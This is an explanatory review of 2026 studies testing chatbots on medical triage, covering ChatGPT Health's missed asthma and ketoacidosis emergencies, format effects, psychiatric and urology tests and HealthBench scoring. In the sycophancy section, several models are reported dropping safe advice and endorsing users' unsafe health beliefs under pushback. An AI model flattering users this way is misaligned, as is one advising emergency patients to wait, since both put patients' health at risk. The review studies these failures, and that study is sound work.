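This reasoning is wrong under the threshold rule, which doesn't require proof of respiratory failure to justify an emergency visit. If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, a 2% chance of an emergency is enough. The signs that ChatGPT Health cited as reassuring were real and lowered the probability of immediate collapse, but the replies recommended waiting because the patient was probably not in respiratory failure yet.

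ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake with ketoacidosis. In some replies, it correctly identified the condition but called it early or mild and advised waiting a day or two, citing the patient's normal potassium, normal kidney function and ability to sip water. Ramaswamy and colleagues object that ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition, however mild it is when the patient asks. All five of these errors occurred in the version with laboratory results. Without the results, ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to hospital every time. The results confirmed the diagnosis but also included normal values that ChatGPT Health could present as good news.

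Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said the chatbot got textbook emergencies right but had trouble where there was an "element of time" (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). This fits the cases, since a stroke is already an emergency when the patient describes it, while the danger for the asthma patient lies in the next few hours. With only two such patients, the study can't show whether the problem extends to other illnesses that worsen over hours, such as sepsis. The chatbot's explanations also may not reveal how it reached its answer, since models can give reasons that did not determine their choice.

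### Other people's opinions, race and sex

In half of the variants, the patient passed on someone else's view, such as a friend's remark that the symptoms were nothing serious. Psychologists call the influence of an early suggestion anchoring. In the borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice differed from its advice to the baseline patient in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and in 8 of 240 without one. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). It is much larger than the fourfold difference in the raw counts because the statistical model accounts for some cases being easier to shift than others.

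This effect is real but easily overstated. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and some of the remarks expressed alarm instead of reassurance. In 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, the advice stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In the urgent and emergency cases with one correct answer, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark than without one (13.4% compared with 17.9%), but chance could explain the difference.

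The team found no significant effect of race, sex or obstacles to care, but this doesn't show that the chatbot treats everyone alike. It under-triaged in 17.0% of responses about Black patients and 14.3% of those about white patients. The data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to about 14 points higher than for white patients. The rates happened to be the same for women (17.0%) and men (14.3%). In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in four of eight responses about Black patients and one of eight about white patients. A gap of that size often arises by chance in 16 responses, but it would be worth checking with several hundred.

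### An unreliable crisis banner

ChatGPT can display a banner headed "Help is available" that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the US helpline. In one of the original scenarios, a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts that included a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

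A reviewer asked for more cases, so the team tested five more scenarios, bringing the total to seven scenarios and 224 responses. The banner appeared at least once for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. It appeared in 41 of the 224 responses (18%), according to counts in the study's supplement.

Mount Sinai's announcement went further and described the alerts as inverted, appearing more reliably for lower-risk patients than for those who had thought about how they would harm themselves. The evidence for this claim is weaker. In the supplement's grouping, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses about active suicidal thoughts with a method in mind and 23 of 96 without one. All 16 came from one scenario and all 23 from another, so replacing a single scenario could reverse the comparison. The article and its supplement also put different scenarios in the higher-risk group, although the banner count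 for that group is the same either way.

The banner is separate from the chatbot's reply. In all 32 responses about the 27-year-old, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the physicians accepted as one of two correct answers. Someone who saw no banner was still told to get help, but got no immediate link to a person who could talk that night.

### OpenAI's reply and the objection to forced answers

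OpenAI disputed the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold and was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company added that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while it worked on safety. Mount Sinai's announcement was therefore wrong to say that 40 million people a day used the tool. That was OpenAI's figure for people asking health questions anywhere in ChatGPT.

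The reviewers had raised a similar objection before publication. One thought the prompts were unlike anything a real patient would write, and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and then assigning its replies to the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept their fixed format and acknowledged it as a limitation, but argued that it probably made ChatGPT Health look better than it would in real use. Their vignettes were complete and well organised, and they doubted that it would do better with the incomplete accounts that real users give. But the instructions prevented the chatbot from asking questions, which can fill the gaps in an incomplete account. Neither side had data on which effect was larger.

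The same reviewer asked whether the chatbot was less confident when it was wrong. The team had collected a confidence percentage with every answer, but the published article does not report how these percentages related to accuracy, so it provides no evidence on calibration.

*Nature Medicine* does not appear to have published any correspondence about the paper. The most detailed challenge came in a separate study.

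### The same cases in four formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 60 vignettes that the Mount Sinai team released. It used only the baseline variant of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man who mentions no outside opinion and no obstacle to care.

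One format used the original prompt word for word. Another kept the original wording but removed the answer format and its rules, so the models could reply in ordinary prose. For the other two, the researchers asked a language model to rewrite each vignette in a patient's voice without adding or dropping facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. The models answered the rewritten messages once in prose and once with a single letter.

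The researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the models under test, judge which triage level each prose answer matched, and averaged their ratings.

Across all 60 vignettes, the format made little difference. The models' answers were within the accepted range 81.8% of the time with the original prompt, 80.6% with the answer format removed, 78.7% with patient-style text answered in prose and 84.4% with patient-style text answered by letter. In the original study, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on these 60 messages. Results for the four emergency vignettes varied far more. The table shows how many responses recommended that the patient go to the emergency department, with a range where the two judges disagreed.

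| Format | Asthma, with measurements | Asthma, symptoms only | Ketoacidosis, with lab results | Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | Under-triage overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 17% |
| Original wording, answer format removed | 5–6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1–5 of 6 | 35% |
| Patient-style text, prose answer | 7–8 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 50% |
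| Patient-style text, forced letter | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 21% |

A typical prose answer to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis was that this looked like ketoacidosis and he should check his glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check. The judges' instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions. They scored every prose answer below D as C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

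"Today" is sooner than 24–48 hours, but the scale has no level between C and D. The judges disagreed on where such answers belonged. When the answer format was removed, one judge counted one of six answers as sending this patient to the emergency department, and the other counted five of the same six.

A patient who follows such advice might be safe. "Be seen today" could mean a clinic appointment at ten in the morning, but at eleven at night it can only mean the emergency department, and a tired patient might decide that the next morning is soon enough. A plan that depends on a ketone reading also requires the patient to have test strips, or to notice the part of the answer about not having them.

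### The asthma attack, format by format

When the message included the measurements, all six models chose the emergency department in both runs of the original prompt. They did so again when they had to answer the patient-style message by choosing a letter. When they answered that message in prose, the judges counted only seven or eight of the 12 answers as emergency advice, so for this version of the case, the prose format made the models look less safe.

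Without the measurements, the models did badly in every format. Their prose answers to the patient-style message advised being seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department, and neither judge scored any of the 12 as D. When the models had to choose a letter, they still mostly chose C. The format therefore can't explain this result. Either the models underestimate the danger or the reference standard is too strict.

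Clinicians disagree about how urgently the asthma patient needed care. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay care for the emergencies ChatGPT Health missed. The physician who audited the replication, a co-author with emergency department experience, did not think the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department at once, and judged a sampled answer recommending C to be safe and appropriate. One physician's opinion doesn't overturn a standard that three physicians based on guidelines, but the original result depends heavily on this one judgement, because asthma produced 28 of the 33 errors.

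The comparison also shows that ChatGPT Health was partly at fault. Given the original prompt and the measurements, it told the baseline asthma patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and did the same in 12 of the 15 other variants. The six other models received the same baseline message, had to answer in the same format, and sent the patient to the emergency department all 12 times. The format can't explain that difference, which must come from the model behind ChatGPT Health, the way OpenAI had set up the product, or both.

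Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four baseline emergency messages. They argue that this 25%, not the 51.6% across all 64 emergency messages, is the fair comparison with their own 17%. However, the baseline happens to make ChatGPT Health look better, because it answered the baseline version of the asthma message without measurements correctly and the other 15 versions incorrectly. Four messages are too few for a reliable rate, and the 64 are mostly repetitions of those four.

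In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers gave two models all 16 variants of the symptoms-only emergencies, using the original prompt. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it for ketoacidosis in all eight variants without an outside opinion, but in only one of the eight with one. For asthma, the count fell from five of eight to two. In the Mount Sinai test, such opinions had a clear effect only in borderline cases. The Claude results suggest that a model that performs well on a plain description of an emergency may still recommend less urgent care when a friend has dismissed the symptoms, which the baseline would not show.

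### Why the team withdrew its first claim

The title of the replication's earliest version, posted in March 2026, attributed the failures to the format of the evaluation and "not model capability". That version reported only an experiment on 17 scenarios that the researchers had produced with language models under a physician's direction. Five models scored 63.6% under exam-style rules and 70.1% when they answered patient-style messages freely. For asthma, when asked to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When allowed to answer in prose, all three recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts. Both Claude models did so in both formats.

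The team concluded from this that natural conversation improved the models' performance. But when they repeated the comparison on Mount Sinai's vignettes, prose answers to patient-style messages scored 3.1 points lower than answers to the original prompt. In the revised paper, the team states that the first claim does not hold in general, and the title now includes the phrase "not only model capability".

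The team gives several reasons for the reversal. The 17 scenarios were their own, and one set of patient-style messages left out measurements that the structured versions contained. Their ketoacidosis patient was much sicker than Mount Sinai's, with three days without insulin, vomiting and rapid breathing, so no model missed the emergency in any format. The first experiment changed several things at once, including the background instructions and the answer format, so nobody could tell which change had helped. The replication changed them separately and showed that much of the apparent harm from natural language arises when a judge has to reduce a paragraph of advice to one of four letters.

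Small changes in wording also had large and inconsistent effects. In the 17-scenario experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency department for the asthma patient in all five attempts with the structured wording, none of five with a realistic patient message and all five with a shorter one. GPT-5.2 chose it in none, four and five of five attempts with the same three wordings. The ranking of the two models therefore reversed between the structured wording and the realistic message.

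Instructions to the model can matter as much as the patient's words. The researchers added several paragraphs telling each model to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs medical attention. On the patient-style messages, GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose from 74.2% for its earlier prose answers to 90.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. These are single runs, and the new instructions also changed the form of the answer. But companies add their own instructions to consumer products, so a model's score without them may be a poor guide to how the product performs.

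The revised conclusion, that the measured rate depends on the format, is narrower and better supported than the original. The design can't show how much of each error is due to the format and how much to the model, because the researchers asked for a new answer in each format instead of rescoring the same one. A model that must choose a single letter may choose D as the cautious option, while the same model may give actually milder advice when it writes a paragraph.

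### Looking inside smaller models

In a companion study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) investigated where in a model the format has its effect. They used three small models whose internal workings anyone can inspect: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether the physicians accepted emergency care for a given vignette.

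While the models were processing the patient's story, the probe separated these vignettes from the rest with a score between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Just before the models began to answer by letter, the score was 0.87 for the smaller Gemma model, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen. The information about urgency was present early on but harder to recover when it was time to answer. This resembles what happened when ChatGPT Health described a danger sign and then chose C. However, the scores fell by similar amounts before prose answers, so the fall alone doesn't explain why the two formats give different results.

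The model's other activity at that moment differed between the two answer formats. When the model was about to give a letter, the parts that responded to medical content were inactive, and those that responded to the multiple-choice instructions dominated. Answering in prose instead of with a letter raised the smaller Gemma model's accuracy from 55.0% to 71.7% but lowered the larger one's from 81.7% to 71.7%. The order of the options accounted for much of the smaller model's difficulty, since its letter score rose to 69.8% when the researchers reassigned the letters A to D among the four recommendations.

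These findings are correlations. When the researchers altered the internal activity linked to the format in the smaller Gemma model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. The three models are also far smaller than those behind consumer chatbots, so the study suggests how ChatGPT Health's errors might arise but does not show that they arise that way.

### The untested second message

Both teams stopped after one reply, so neither tested ChatGPT Health in a conversation. The Mount Sinai team used the real product but constrained its answer. The Macquarie team let the models answer freely, but it had no access to ChatGPT Health in Australia, so it tested the underlying models of three companies.

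By a keyword count, 60% of the 720 prose answers to patient-style messages made the urgency depend on information missing from the message, such as a glucose reading or whether the chest tightness came back. About 37% asked the patient at least one question. If the conversation had continued, the asthma patient might have reported that the inhaler had worn off again after an hour, and a good chatbot would then have sent the patient to hospital. The patient might instead have replied "I feel a bit better now" and been told it was fine to wait, and nobody knows which would have been more common.

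No one appears to have published a retest of the 60 cases on the models that have since replaced the one tested in January, though Mount Sinai said it would evaluate updated versions. The closest evidence covers different patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory questions.

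Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the patient's replies are written in advance, so that a model can ask questions and get the same facts every time before anyone scores its advice. They call this the most important experiment missing from the field, and say their own work lacks it too.

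## Other tests on written cases: which emergencies are missed and what shifts advice towards waiting

ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate of 51.6% came from only two patients. Four other studies published in 2026 tested chatbots on a wider range of emergencies. Most of the models in one study missed none of the emergencies, while the model in another missed nearly all of them.

### Breathing problems

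*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots through their public websites between 1 and 15 July 2026. The researchers took 100 questions from public patient enquiries, and an expert panel wrote another 50. A third of the 150 questions were high-risk, meaning the person needed emergency care immediately. Respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Their five-level scale included same-day care, which the Mount Sinai scale lacked.

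| Outcome | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, all 150 questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, 50 high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Over-triage, all 150 questions | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Major safety error, all 150 questions | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Complete safety-netting, 100 questions that needed it | 88% | 79% | 70% |

The rates for high-risk questions may be slightly too low. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable recommendation for 42 of the 50 high-risk questions and under-triaged 4, which leaves 4 answers. None of these can be over-triage, because no answer can over-triage an emergency. At most two can have lacked a clear recommendation, because only two of its answers to all 150 questions did. The published counts therefore leave at least two high-risk answers unexplained. The counts for the other two chatbots have similar gaps.

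The most common major safety errors were delayed referral, false reassurance despite warning signs, and unsupported advice about prescription drugs or oxygen. The researchers sent no second message, so a chatbot that sensibly asked for more information, such as how fast someone was breathing, never received an answer.

### Psychiatric emergencies without a suicide plan

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* tests psychiatric illnesses, which the Mount Sinai test barely covered. In late March 2026, the researchers gave 15 models 112 vignettes, evenly divided among routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24–48 hours and immediate emergency care. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them all. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each one into a message of about 560 words that included every fact needed for triage.

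The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time by recommending assessment within 24–48 hours. Qwen3-235B missed 8 of 28 and Llama 4 Maverick missed 6 of 28, together more than half of the total. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 missed two each, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4 missed one each. The other seven missed none: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Mistral Large 2512 and GPT-4o, a 2024 model whose result is now only of historical interest. But with only 28 emergencies per model, a model that missed none could still have a true miss rate of up to 12%.

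All 23 misses came from nine vignettes. Seven of the 15 models under-triaged a person with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe alone. Five under-triaged a person with dementia and sudden severe confusion who was refusing food, fluids and essential medication. The models often described the danger accurately, then justified waiting by pointing out that the person had no suicide plan or was not violent. For the confused patient, one model noted that there was no stroke or chest pain. ChatGPT Health had similarly cited the absence of a textbook sign as a reason for the asthma patient to wait.

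In a few of the misses, the label didn't match the urgency of the written answer. In two answers, the model recommended immediate hospital admission but chose the 24–48 hour label, so a patient who read the whole answer would have received the right advice. Llama 4 Maverick said that a person who had tried to force their way into a neighbour's home with a hunting knife posed an immediate risk, yet it chose the same label.

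### Too much caution in the middle, and confidence everywhere

The same models often recommended care sooner than the psychiatrists intended. They over-triaged 53.8% of routine cases, 80.4% of cases that needed assessment within a week and 47.6% of cases that needed it within 24–48 hours. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, was most accurate in the middle of the urgency scale.

Some of this over-triage reflects disagreement about the right answer. When 50 clinicians rated the vignettes independently, two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time on average. The models still over-triaged 71.1% of cases where at least three-quarters of the clinicians chose assessment within a week. Using the clinicians' ratings also raised the share of emergencies missed to 8.1% (35 of 430).

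The models mostly ranked the cases by urgency in a similar order but set the thresholds between levels differently. The researchers used each model's answers to one set of messages to calculate a correction, then applied it to the model's answers to reworded versions of the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the models missed no more emergencies than before. This suggests that much of the problem lies in the thresholds, though nobody has tested the corrections on new patients.

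The models' stated confidence was almost useless for deciding whether to seek a second opinion. They rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, but only about 53% of their answers matched the intended level.

### Recognising the emergency but giving dangerous advice

The best results come from *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. On 15 August 2026, researchers in Beijing gave 50 written cases in Chinese to Kimi 3.0, DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant. They entered each case three times on each system's website, with no instructions about format. The cases included testicular torsion, in which a twisted cord cuts off the blood supply to a testicle, and urinary retention.

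Four of the six systems recommended emergency care in all 75 of their answers to emergencies. Kimi missed one, and Claude missed five across three vignettes. No system recommended emergency care in more than 4% of its answers to non-emergencies. The systems had more trouble deciding whether the remaining patients needed a clinic appointment. When staying at home was enough, they recommended it in 51.5% to 87.9% of answers.

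Cai and colleagues, who ran the study, point out that the conditions have distinctive symptoms and that a three-level scale makes the task easier. But some vignettes included misleading cues, such as a patient who played down the symptoms or a relative who suggested a harmless cause.

However, the urologists judged that 28 of the 900 answers (3.1%) contained a dangerous error, meaning one that could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment. Only six answers missed an emergency, so at least 22 of the answers with dangerous errors did not. For example, a chatbot could correctly tell a person with a twisted testicle to go to hospital but give harmful advice about what to do on the way.

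### Consistently wrong

Making a chatbot's answers more consistent from one attempt to the next doesn't necessarily make them safer. Harada (2026) showed this in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model is from 2024, so the error rate is outdated.

Harada combined Japanese symptom vignettes with invented people of different ages, incomes and levels of anxiety. The model had to choose one of ten actions, from rest to calling an ambulance. In six red-flag scenarios, it chose an action not urgent enough in 99.7% to 100% of answers, depending on the settings. It usually chose self-care for a sudden severe headache and for a swollen face with throat discomfort.

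Harada then turned down the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. In the red-flag cases, the share of repeated answers that matched the most common one rose from about 45% to about 92%. The answers became more consistent, but under-triage stayed at 100%.

The test probably exaggerates the danger. The model had to behave as a layperson and avoid treatment advice, so it may have been predicting what an ordinary person would do instead of giving advice. It also often indicated in a separate field that the person should act immediately, but the main score did not count that field. No panel of clinicians set the reference answers, although those for a swollen throat or uncontrolled bleeding are hard to dispute.

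Current chatbots also vary between attempts, though less. When the respiratory researchers repeated all 150 questions about a week later, ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent advice for 94.0%, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 89.3% and Grok 4.1 for 84.7%. Those figures include pairs of answers that were wrong in the same way. The two answers differed by at least two levels of urgency, or switched between emergency care and routine or home care, for two questions with ChatGPT, five with Gemini and eight with Grok.

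### Harm by omission and by commission

Under-triage is one kind of error of omission, in which a model leaves out something the patient needs. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured these errors separately from errors of commission, in which a model recommends something harmful. For a simple urinary infection, failing to explain which symptoms mean the patient should return would be an error of omission, and prescribing an opioid would be an error of commission.

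The benchmark has 100 cases, adapted from written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by whether the benefits outweighed the harms. An error counted as severe only if all three gave the action the most extreme rating. The latest version, from mid-2026, compares 20 general and medical language models with four clinical tools that search medical references before answering.

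Individual systems made errors with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

These percentages do not measure how often patients come to harm. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. The cases also differ from symptom questions asked by the public, because a doctor had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down in medical language. Most of the problems were puzzling but not urgent. A layperson would find it harder to supply the facts and to notice what the answer left out.

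The evidence on questions from lay people is older. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a test by Draelos and colleagues in which four chatbots gave unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of 222 patient questions. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, so these rates also describe earlier models rather than current ones.

### How the wording of a message changes the advice

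People with the same illness usually describe it differently. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the style of patients' messages while keeping the medical facts the same. They used summaries of cancer patients with questions attached, and health questions from Reddit. They tested GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. All four predate 2025, so the results do not describe current models.

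To allow for chance variation, the researchers also resubmitted the original messages and subtracted the resulting changes. The table gives the remaining effect in percentage points. The last column covers only people who clinicians judged to need more care.

| Change to the message | Extra shifts to self-care | Extra shifts to self-care that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful or dramatic language | 6.5 | 5.9 |
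| All lower case | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Extra spaces | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Exclamation marks | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain language | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |

Typing errors therefore mattered less than tone. The effects also differed by sex. When the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

MIT News reported that such changes make a model more likely to recommend self-management. Gourabathina and colleagues more cautiously say that their results show instability and that no particular change will reliably shift advice in one direction. Overall accuracy did not change, and the table counts only shifts towards less care. A language model also wrote some of the altered messages and classified all the answers.

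Some shifts towards self-care will be improvements if the model was too cautious to begin with. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a related comparison with human clinicians, models recommended visits for cancer patients far more often than the clinicians did. The errors in the last column of the table are therefore more concerning than the shifts themselves.

Newer models may be less sensitive to style, but the evidence is thin. In the psychiatric study, GPT-5.4 wrote a second set of messages from the same vignettes, without working from Claude Opus 4.6's versions, and average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two sets. Both sets were fluent, though, and messages from a frightened person typing on a phone may not be. Wu and colleagues instead added details that specialists agreed should not affect the recommendations, such as an extra item of medical history,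 and every model's performance fell.

### When the patient argues back

People also argue with advice they don't want. A man told to go to hospital at midnight may reply that he had the same pain last year and it went away. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, can then lead the chatbot to drop its good advice and tell him he can wait.

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 conversations in which a user holds an unsafe belief and keeps defending it. The user first asks about the belief, then cites personal experience, then friends and family, then articles or videos, and finally demands agreement. A third of the conversations concern symptoms that the user plays down to avoid seeking care. Across 20 models, the share of answers that endorsed the unsafe belief changed as follows:

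| Stage of the conversation | Unsafe agreement |
|---|---|
| First question | 5.9% |
| Personal experience | 58.5% |
| Friends and family | 39.0% |
| Articles or videos | 73.4% |
| Demand for agreement | 75.7% |

Many answers at the middle stage were too vague to classify, so the dip there is not a recovery. Symptom conversations produced the most unsafe agreement of the three kinds. Each model's average over all five stages ranged from 21.9% for GPT-5.4-Mini to 67.9% for a small Gemma model, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 66.1%. Explicit instructions not to give in lowered the overall average from 58.0% to 43.9%.

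In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates. In 1.2 million trials, they tested five models on 500 medical questions, each paired with a false claim. When the user challenged a correct answer, the models gave in 6.99% of the time, or 5.05% when the user claimed to be a layperson. When the false claim was already in the first message, they accepted it 2.53% of the time.

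The choice of models doesn't explain the gap between the two studies, because two models appear in both. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the user in 65.4% of answers in the first study but gave in after 9.45% of challenges in the second. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 34.9% and 0.41%. The number of challenges isn't the main reason either, since unsafe agreement in the first study had already reached 58.5% after a single challenge.

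Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap. Joy and Farhan counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the user's belief at all, even if it included sensible warnings. Ping and colleagues included a challenge only if the model had first answered correctly. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, which also had the lowest rate after a challenge, though its judgements agreed well with human raters'. The subject matter also differed, and a model may keep its answer to a factual question about a disease but change its advice when someone says that their own chest feels fine now.

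Both studies found that a challenge after the first answer is more dangerous than a false belief in the opening message. An older test had found the opposite, as Ping and colleagues acknowledge. If the newer results hold, tests that stop after one message will miss much of the problem. The Mount Sinai test, for example, put the friends' reassuring remarks in the opening message. But neither of the newer studies tested the strongest models in consumer chatbots, so the rates for today's users could be much lower.

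Pressure can also lead to too much care. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) describes simulated emergency patients who press for treatment that goes against guidelines. A model that agrees with everyone would recommend needless care to some users and discourage others from getting care they need.

### The studies side by side

For every study, the table gives under-triage as a share of emergencies and over-triage as a share of all other cases. The over-triage rates for the respiratory study are therefore higher here than those given earlier, which were shares of all 150 questions.

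| Study | Models and date | Cases | Under-triage of emergencies | Over-triage of other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1; July 2026 | 150, including 50 emergencies | 8%, 16%, 22% | 8%, 10%, 11% |
| *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* | 15 models; March 2026 | 112, including 28 emergencies | 5.5% (0% to 29% by model) | 61% |
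| *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* | Six systems; August 2026 | 50, including 25 emergencies | 0% to 6.7% | 0% to 4%, counting only needless emergency advice |
| Harada | gpt-4o-mini, a 2024 model; published March 2026 | 30, including 6 emergencies | 99.7% to 100% | 0%, with any advice short of emergency care accepted |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health; January 2026 | 30 with one correct answer, including 4 emergency vignettes about 2 patients | 51.6% | 29% |

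A combined under-triage rate for these studies would depend too heavily on one of them. Adding up every emergency answer in the table gives a rate of about 60%, but leaving out Harada's study reduces it to about 8%. That study contributes more than half of the answers because it ran six scenarios repeatedly on one small, old model. Giving each study equal weight would not help, because a study of two patients would then count as much as one of 50 different emergencies.

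The studies also define errors differently. "See a doctor today" has its own level on the respiratory scale but not on the psychiatric one, and the urology scale puts an appointment tomorrow at the same level as one next month. Some researchers accepted a range of answers for difficult cases, while others accepted only one. Most importantly, none of them chose cases in proportion to what people ask chatbots, so averaging their results would not show how often chatbots tell users with emergencies to wait.

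## Tests of whether chatbots ask for missing facts and admit uncertainty

Most of the vignettes in these tests gave the chatbot every fact it needed, but people's own messages often leave some out. Someone who types "I feel dizzy" may have skipped lunch or may be having a stroke, and no model can tell which from that message alone. Researchers have studied four ways a chatbot can respond to missing facts, and a model can be good at one and bad at the others.

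### Four replies to "I feel dizzy"

| Behaviour | Example of a reply | Use to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for missing facts | "Did it start suddenly? Do you have chest pain, weakness on one side or trouble speaking?" | The answers could change the advice |
| Stating a degree of confidence | "There's about a 95% chance that this is harmless." | Helps only if the figure is well calibrated |
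| Declining to answer | "I can't tell what is causing this." | Avoids a wrong answer but leaves the person to judge the urgency alone |
| Adding a general disclaimer | "I'm an AI, not a doctor." | Applies equally to every other complaint |

Only asking for missing facts can help distinguish symptoms caused by a skipped lunch from those caused by a stroke. A stated probability can mislead even when it is accurate. Many people would take a 95% chance of being fine as permission to stay at home, but the remaining 5% is well above the 2% threshold at which a cautious adviser would send someone to the emergency department.

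### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is a widely used test of open-ended health answers. It contains 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a member of the public or a health professional, grouped into seven themes that include emergency referral, handling uncertainty and context seeking. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quotes OpenAI as saying that it made the conversations realistic but selected them for difficulty. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of everyday answers are bad.

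The model under test writes one reply to the user's last message. Another model, GPT-4.1, then decides separately whether the reply meets each criterion. A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for things a good answer should not do. The score is

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points available).

Suppose a chatbot replies to the dizzy user: "You are dehydrated. Lie down, drink some water, and call an ambulance if you get chest pain or weakness on one side." An invented set of criteria might score the reply like this:

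| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about red flags such as weakness, chest pain or trouble speaking | +10 | No |
| Says when to call an ambulance | +8 | Yes |
| Asks when the dizziness began and what it feels like | +5 | No |
| Advises sitting or lying down | +4 | Yes |
| Says that the message is not enough to identify the cause | +3 | No |
| States a single cause as certain | −8 | Yes |

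The positive points add up to 30, and the reply scores 8 + 4 − 8 = 4, or 13%. Without its first sentence, it would have scored 12, or 40%. A reply that did everything right except say when to call an ambulance would score 22, or 73%, even though that omission could matter more than everything else to someone having a stroke.

A model earns points under this method for asking a good question, but the exchange ends there, so HealthBench doesn't test whether the model would use the answer well.

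### Scores and the professional version

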